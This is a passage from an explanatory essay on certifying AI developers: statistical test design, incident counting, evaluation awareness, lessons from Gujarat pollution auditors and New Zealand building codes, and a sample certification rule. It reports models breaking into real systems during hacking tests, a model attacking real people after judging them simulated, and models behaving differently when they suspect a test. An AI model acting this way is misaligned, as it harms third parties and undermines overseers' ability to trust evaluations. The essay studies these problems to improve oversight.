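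Picking the best run can greatly raise a developer's chance of passing. Suppose a certifier allows at most 15 failures in 1,000 tasks, and a developer's true failure rate is 20 in 1,000. One version of its model has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten equally good versions and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 80%, typically with 13 or 14 failures in the submitted result. A certifier that knows about the other nine can ask for one new run of the chosen version, which brings the chance back down to about 15%.

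Tuning a model to a benchmark is harder to detect than a lucky run or memorised answers. An assessor can catch those with new questions of the same kind, but a model tuned to the tastes of a particular sort of voter will do well with that voter again. To find out whether the improvement is more general, the assessor has to try a different kind of task. Private questions, such as Gray Swan's, make both memorising and tuning more difficult.

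### Incidents that nobody finds

Counts of incidents depend on how thoroughly someone searches for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a Claude model reviewed 9.2 million, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

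Anthropic probably searched harder than most companies would have, and it published its own mistake, but its first count was a quarter too low. A company that hadn't searched at all could truthfully have said that it knew of no incidents. A certifier that only compares reported incidents will therefore tend to favour whoever searches least. If two developers each have 20 incidents, and one finds 15 while the other finds 5, the more diligent one will appear to have three times as many.

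An assessor could correct for this by planting known failures in a developer's logs and checking how many the developer finds. A developer that finds 15 of 20 planted failures catches about 75%, so if it also reports 15 real incidents, there were probably about 20. The 75% is quite rough with only 20 planted failures, and the method works only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. Even so, comparing corrected figures would be fairer than comparing raw counts.

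### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas engineers had to program Volkswagen's cars to do so. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if the model can tell the two apart and acts on the difference. The 96% figure covers only whether the model can tell them apart. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

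Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in one test environment. The rate was 34% normally and 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

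In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what the Volkswagen case would suggest. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did, and the right explanation and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. So at least some bad results may come from models that misunderstand what the tester wants. Hsu and Arnesen work for OpenAI, which would benefit if its models were safer than they appear in tests, although that doesn't explain the experiment's results.

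*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the bias could go either way. A model might behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it thinks nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. The effect may be small for some models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing explicit thoughts about being tested hardly changed the answers.

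Developers could help by publishing how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and whether for better or worse, because a certifier needs to know both. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of either the size or the direction of the effect on behaviour.

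A modest gap between tests and use can greatly weaken a record. In the example of developers A and B, B failed on 1% of its tests and overtook A after 648 of them. Now suppose that a developer's failure rate in use typically differs from its rate in tests by half a percentage point, in an unknown direction. This adds a variance of 0.25 squared percentage points that no amount of testing removes, and the weight on B's record becomes

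w = 0.75 / (0.75 + 243/n + 0.25),

where 0.75 is the variance that the audit leaves unexplained and 243 is the chance variance of one test, both in squared percentage points. B still needs a weight of two thirds to overtake A, which now takes 1,944 tests instead of 648. If the typical gap is a full percentage point, the weight can never exceed 0.43, and B never overtakes A at all.

When a certifier compares two developers that both have records, a gap that is the same for both cancels out. Judging by the two Fable models, though, the gap will often differ. A certifier can also allow for the gap with a safety margin. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, notes that the EU's code of practice already requires companies to include one when they decide how much risk to accept.

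A better solution is to make tests more like real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the task itself may make a model suspect it is being tested, for example because the stakes are unusually high. If customers give it the same kinds of task, it will be just as suspicious in use, so the test is still representative. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes running the new model on real conversations with the users' identities removed. This method works best for finding ordinary failures, since real conversations contain few of the dangerous situations assessors most want to test.

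A bad result should count even if the model suspected it was being tested. During a test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A certifier should therefore count a failure in full, and be more cautious about a clean run.

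Sometimes a test shows very little, and the assessor should say so. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Few clients want to pay for that conclusion, and an assessor that depends on its clients may be reluctant to give it.

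### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator requires factories with high pollution potential to have outside auditors measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

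Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. This was despite rules that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

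The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
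4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to factories under the old system, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with real pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For smoke and dust, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

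The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from a change in who did the audits.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. But the pollution that auditors reported was 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old system. Anyone who read only the auditors' reports would have thought the reform had made pollution worse. An AI certifier that introduces stricter assessors should also expect reported failures to rise at first, even if the systems are improving.

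The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment, for example, would achieve without back-checks. Some false reporting also continued. Auditors still reported 39% of smoke and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them in the year before the study. Responsible Care's auditors had no comparable regulator behind them, which may partly explain why adding them achieved so little.

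### Who chooses AI assessors

AI developers usually choose their own assessors and often pay them. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to study unreleased models. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings that suggests why payment matters. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

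Desai wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships and undergo independent quality reviews. She warns especially about firms that assess controls they helped to design. The rules are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors already needed qualifications and licences and still reported false readings. The quality reviews could make more difference, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of just reading the assessor's files.

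FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes removing all developer money from the US government's classified tests by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. Under the current order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and FAS reasonably objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. A research centre that relies on the Defense Department for money might find it hard to contradict the government, but it would have less reason to please a developer.

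AI raises a problem that Gujarat's factories didn't, because a model can work on its own evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems that evaluated them. This saves time, and there is no sign that either model interfered with its own test. But an assessor that uses a model this way should have someone else check the result, as it would if a developer's staff had written the test.

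The main argument for the present arrangement is that assessors can't do much without the developer's cooperation. They need access to unreleased models and internal records, and the developer's engineers often know best how to run the model. Gujarat's auditors measured eight standard pollutants by standard methods, so one auditor could easily replace another. AI testing is much less settled, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is still notoriously difficult. Skilled testers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet in tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, which it had invited in.

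This argument supports cooperation well but gives little reason to let developers choose their assessors. Gujarat's factories also had to let auditors in and show them where to measure. A developer could agree in advance to give the same access to any assessor on a list, and a central fund could pay whichever one the certifier picked. But few organisations can test frontier models well, so the list would be short at first, and a developer could reasonably reject an assessor that works for a competitor.

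Back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories. A second assessor can rerun a random 20% of the tests on the same model version, if the developer keeps that version available. If the first assessor had falsified 29 of 100 results, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of them. One mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, since models don't always give the same answer twice, but a pattern of mismatches in the developer's favour would be hard to explain that way.

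### When a reported result counts as an observation

A result that fails either of the first two checks below has no value as an observation. The remaining checks help a certifier decide how much to discount a result.

1. Could the failure have happened? A test for cheating has to give the model a chance to cheat, and a refused task isn't a success.
2. Did somebody look for the failure, and does anyone know roughly what share of failures the search misses?
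3. Is the case independent of the others? Repeated runs of one scenario, or of one model when the certificate covers the whole developer, count for much less than their number suggests.
4. Did the tester fix the tasks and the pass mark before seeing any results, and report every run, including those of versions that the developer dropped?
5. Is the tested system the one that the certificate covers, with the same model version, instructions and filters?
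6. Could the developer have seen the questions beforehand, or trained the model on very similar ones?
7. Do the tasks resemble what customers ask for, and did somebody other than the developer choose them?
8. Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? If nobody has checked, a clean run deserves a discount, but a failure still counts in full.
9. Did the developer choose or pay the assessor? If so, the result is worth more once somebody independent has repeated a random part of the work.

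## Writing the certification rule

A certifier needs a written rule before it sees any results, so that developers know what to aim for and can't accuse it of favouritism. FAS complains that no public criteria determine which companies qualify as "trusted partners", which get early access to frontier models under the US executive order of June 2026.

### Six choices

The rule has to settle six things, in roughly this order, because each choice limits the later ones.

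1. The harm. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague to count, but an assessor can count how often an agent deletes a customer's files without permission.
2. The unit, which can be a developer, a model or a product.
3. The evidence. The certifier decides which practices and which results count, and who collects them.
4. The pass mark, which depends on what each kind of mistake costs.
5. The term. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit, draws on cybersecurity to suggest that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it goes out of date.
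6. The grounds for withdrawal. Unless these include bad results, a developer can keep its certificate by documenting its failures well, as it can under ISO 42001.

### Prescribed practices, management systems and performance standards

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three forms of regulation by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A rule can prescribe practices, such as installing a particular filter. It can require a management system, in which each company identifies its own risks and plans how to control them. Or it can set a performance standard, such as a maximum failure rate, and let the company decide how to meet it. The paper is about government regulation, but a private certifier has the same options.

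The best choice depends on how similar the firms are, including whether their technology stays the same over time, and on how cheaply a regulator can measure results:

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are similar and stable | Prescribed practices or a performance standard | Prescribed practices |
| Firms differ or change quickly | Performance standard | Management system |

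When firms are similar, a regulator can find one good method and require it of everyone. When results are cheap to measure, it can require results without knowing the best method. When neither is true, it can require firms to plan, because they understand their own risks better than it does. But a firm may write a costly plan and not carry it out. Massachusetts, for example, required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to follow their plans.

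Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI calls for management systems because it has too many uses and changes too fast for fixed rules or uniform tests. They cite evidence that required planning reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. Their argument is persuasive for AI as a whole, but a certificate can cover a single harm. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tasks, such as braking in a car, and deleting the wrong files is also narrow enough to test. Whether a certificate should rest on documented practice or measured results therefore depends largely on which harm it covers.

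A certifier can also combine the forms, as American meat inspectors do. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes a system introduced in 1997 that requires each plant to identify where contamination could occur and control it. Government inspectors also test samples for Salmonella against enforceable limits. For E. coli, regulators lacked the data to justify a limit, so the plants do their own tests and inspectors check only that the tests take place. An AI certifier could set limits for failures it can count and require a management system for the rest.

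### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand shows how a performance standard can fail. Its old building code told builders which methods to use. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, a new code, in force from 1 January 1993, stated what buildings had to achieve, and the government hoped this would encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders began using cheaper cladding, and some of the buildings leaked. The damage began to appear in the mid-1990s but became a national scandal only in 2002. May cites reports that up to 18,000 homes were affected, and *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives an estimate of $11.3 billion for the total liability.

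The law let private certifiers approve buildings, and local councils had to accept their certificates. It didn't specify any inspections during construction. Many certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the councils could judge whether a new kind of wall would stay dry. Developers could choose where to build and whether to go to the council or a private certifier, which led to what May calls a "race to the bottom" in approvals.

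May doesn't blame performance standards as such. Similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where codes were more prescriptive, but authorities there noticed and responded sooner. Zuccollo and Hensen also question the usual view that the performance-based law was at fault. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback, because councils applied the code separately and had no good way to learn from each other's failures.

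The building code was a performance standard in name, but hardly anyone measured performance. A certifier who approved a new wall was predicting that it wouldn't leak, often without good evidence. An AI certificate that required agents to be "reliable" and let each assessor decide what that meant would have the same flaw. To avoid it, the rule needs a numerical standard for reliability, a common way of measuring it, and a duty to report later failures to every assessor.

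### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes splitting regulation between governments and private regulators. A government would set a target for results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Every company in the field would have to hire one. Each regulator could develop its own methods, such as software that monitors the cars' data for dangerous driving. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because a regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its licence.

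A government can pool the results of all of a regulator's clients, so it may learn whether the regulator is any good long before it could judge each client separately. But pooling helps little when a regulator has few clients. If six frontier developers shared three regulators, each regulator would have only two clients on average.

The main objection is that private regulators depend for income on the companies they regulate, and may help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark accept that their proposal works only if governments supervise the regulators properly. As warnings, they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the American aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. New Zealand is a closer precedent, since builders there could choose among competing certifiers. The proposal could still work, but the government would have to take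 its own measurements, which governments have often neglected to do.

Changing how governments pay regulators could help. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two schemes in a theoretical model. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour destabilises the market, while paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour can keep it healthy. The second scheme still requires someone else to find out what the regulators missed, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

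California has adopted a related but much weaker idea. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says these bodies must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit mostly checks practice, whereas Hadfield and Clark want governments to judge regulators by results.

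### Setting the pass mark from costs

Suppose a good developer is one whose systems fail on less than 2% of tasks, and p is the probability, given all the evidence, that an applicant is good. Let C_bad be the cost of certifying a bad developer and C_good the cost of refusing a good one. Certifying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_bad, and refusing has an expected cost of p × C_good. Certifying is therefore better when

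p > C_bad / (C_bad + C_good).

If certifying a bad developer costs nine times as much as refusing a good one, p must exceed 9/10, or 90%.

This can be turned into a number of tests. In the example of developers A and B, the audit predicts a failure rate of 1.5% for A, which passed, and 2.5% for B, which didn't. Under the usual statistical model for failure rates, A has about a 76% chance of being good before any tests and B about 31%. The table shows roughly how many independent tests without a failure each would then need:

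| Cost of certifying a bad developer, relative to refusing a good one | Pass mark | Clean tests A needs | Clean tests B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 70 |
| 3 times | 75% | 0 | 170 |
| 9 times | 90% | 70 | 270 |
| 19 times | 95% | 110 | 340 |
| 99 times | 99% | 220 | 480 |

If the pass mark is 90%, a developer that passes the audit needs about 200 fewer clean tests. That is a real advantage, but a rival with a good model and automated tests can easily overcome it.

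Few developers will pass every test. A developer with a true failure rate of 1% has only about an even chance of completing 70 tests without a failure. But A can also reach 90% with two failures in 200 tests, and B can with seven in 700.

The rule should count the harm that wrong decisions do to customers and the public, because the certifier's own interests can differ from theirs. A certifier funded by fees loses money when it refuses an applicant, while one blamed for every scandal may refuse too many. The pass mark should also depend on the certificate's legal effect. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). People harmed by a wrongly certified developer would then also have lost their compensation, so the pass mark would have needed to be higher.

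A single pass mark for many harms is hard to justify. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit usefully stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the first allows a model to answer one forbidden question in 20, a rate that may be tolerable for insults and far too high for instructions on making explosives.

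### A newcomer with no record

Developer A has a 76% chance of being good, so a certifier with a pass mark of 90% has to refuse it or find another way to certify it.

Refusing every developer that lacks a record protects customers from unknown companies, but it mainly benefits incumbents. If buyers insist on a certificate, a newcomer can't get the customers it needs to build a record, while established companies keep adding to theirs. Customers also lose if the newcomer was better than the incumbents. Certifying on the audit alone helps newcomers but harms customers, since about a quarter of the developers certified this way would be bad.

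Test results can replace much of the missing history, at least for a certificate that covers one model. The cost still favours large companies. If an audit and tests cost $300,000, that is 3% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million a year and 0.003% for one that earns $10 billion. May also notes that large firms might be better able to develop their own ways of meeting a performance standard. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help newcomers, although incumbents would object to paying for their competitors' tests.

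A provisional certificate is another option if it reduces the harm from a mistake. Suppose it covers only customers who keep daily backups, so a deleted file does them little harm. If this lowers the harm of certifying a bad developer from nine times to three times the harm of refusing a good one, the pass mark falls to 75%, and A just qualifies. Customers without daily backups would have to wait, which seems fair.

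### Catastrophic harms

When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the formula sets a pass mark that nobody can meet. If wrongly certifying a developer does 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the certifier has to be 99.99% sure that the developer is good. No audit or feasible number of tests can justify that much confidence, and the certifier can't wait for a track record because the catastrophe would have to happen first.

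The certifier could decline to certify anything about catastrophic harms and leave them to governments. This avoids false assurance, but it does not help insurers or buyers, and it removes one incentive for developers to take precautions. The certifier could instead certify only that a developer takes certain precautions. Developers would then pay for measures that might not work, and the public could easily mistake the certificate for a promise of safety.

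A third option is to test for warning signs. American nuclear regulators, for example, track unplanned reactor shutdowns and how often safety systems are unavailable. According to May, 60% of the regulator's staff who answered a survey thought this approach would reduce safety margins. For AI, Hadfield and Clark suggest that experts could license testing firms to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The firms would have to provide "high confidence" that it doesn't, and the experts would decide what that meant.

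Tests for warning signs are more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one. A model that guides a novice through making a pathogen should fail, but one that refuses might still comply with a cleverer request. The most defensible rule is probably to require both precautions and these tests, and to state on the certificate that neither shows how likely a catastrophe is.

The certifier also needs a way to act before harm occurs, because losing a certificate doesn't take a dangerous model off the market. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, licensed verification bodies would tell the US attorney general if a model posed an imminent threat, and the government could ask a court to intervene, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and campaigns for such bodies.

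### A sharp change of model

When a developer replaces its model, the certifier can let the certificate continue until the next review, end it at once, or extend it briefly while assessors test the new model. Letting it continue is convenient for developers but leaves their customers relying on evidence about a product they no longer use. Ending it at once protects customers but is hard on companies that release often, and it could discourage a company from fixing a security flaw. A short extension is reasonable for small changes but riskier for an entirely new model, which could do a lot of damage in a month.

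The rule therefore has to say which changes are major. Coglianese and Crum cite a US government memorandum, since withdrawn, that called for tests at least once a year and after "significant modifications". Developers could call every change minor under that wording. A list would be clearer, and could include a newly trained model, a new tool that lets an agent do more, and a loosened filter. Assessors can also run the same tasks on the old and new versions, but they would need about 770 independent tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%.

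### Good practice with bad results

Sometimes a developer meets every audit requirement and its systems still fail too often. The American meat industry had this problem despite its mandatory safety plans. May reports that a ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001, but inspectors didn't act, and in summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

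Letting a developer keep its certificate while it makes corrections protects careful companies from bad luck and avoids punishing those that search hardest for their own failures, but customers bear the risk in the meantime. Withdrawing the certificate at once protects customers but penalizes those companies, and it may encourage developers to hide incidents. Coglianese and Crum suggest a middle course for technology with a poor record: stricter terms, such as more frequent monitoring or fuller disclosure of test results.

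Before acting on bad results, a certifier should check whether harder tasks, a more thorough search or chance explains them. If none of these does, the results should outweigh the audit. Suppose an audited developer with a predicted failure rate of 1.5% fails 3% of 1,000 independent tests. The weighted average of the predicted and measured rates is about 2.8%, well above the 2% limit, so the developer's practices weren't enough even though they passed the audit.

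### A sample rule

The illustrative rule below uses figures from the invented example of A and B, so a real certifier would have to estimate its own.

**Certificate for AI agents that handle customers' files (illustration only)**

1. Harm. The certificate covers deleting, changing or sharing a customer's files without permission. It makes no claim about any other harm.
2. Unit. It covers one version of one model, with its instructions, filters and tools. It does not cover the developer's other models.
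3. Entry. The developer must keep records that identify the version on sale, report incidents, and give assessors access for repeat tests.
4. Practice. An assessor audits the developer. The predicted failure rate is 1.5% if it passes and 2.5% if it doesn't.
5. Results. The certifier chooses the assessors and pays them from a central fund. They fix the number of tasks in advance, run at least 200 independent ones, and publish every result, including refusals.
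6. Weight. With n independent tasks, the weight on the observed failure rate is n / (n + 196) after a passed audit and n / (n + 324) after a failed one. The rest goes to the predicted rate.
7. Pass mark. The certifier grants the certificate if the probability that the true failure rate is below 2%, calculated from the same evidence, exceeds 90%.
8. Newcomers. A developer without test results can get a provisional certificate for six months if that probability is at least 75%. It covers only customers who keep daily backups.
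9. Term. The certificate lasts one year. It expires earlier for any version with a newly trained model, a tool that lets the agent do more, or a loosened filter. The old version keeps its certificate. Its record counts as no more than 100 observations of the new one.
10. Minor changes. The developer reports any other change within two days, and assessors retest the model within 30.
11. Withdrawal. The certifier suspends the certificate if the probability falls below 80%, and withdraws it if the developer doesn't pass new tests within 60 days. It withdraws the certificate at once for false records, hidden incidents or refused access.
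12. Review. Each year the certifier compares its predicted failure rates with later results, publishes the comparison and corrects the figures in this rule.

Clauses 6 and 7 together determine how many failures a developer can have:

| Independent tasks | Failures allowed after a passed audit | Failures allowed after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | Cannot pass yet |
| 1,000 | 15 | 12 |
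| 10,000 | 183 | 180 |

The audit decides the outcome for many developers with 200 tasks, but for hardly any with 10,000. The threshold is 90% for getting a certificate and 80% for losing it, so that one unlucky failure doesn't change the result. For example, a developer that passes with two failures in 200 tasks and then has a third falls to about 81%, so it keeps its certificate.

Under this rule, A gets a provisional certificate at once, and a full one if it fails no more than two of its first 200 tasks. B gets a full certificate with seven failures in 700 tasks, despite its failed audit. When B releases a new model, its old record counts as 100 tasks with one failure, which gives the new model about a 46% chance of being good. B would then need about 230 new tests without a failure to get its certificate back, compared with 270 if it had no record.
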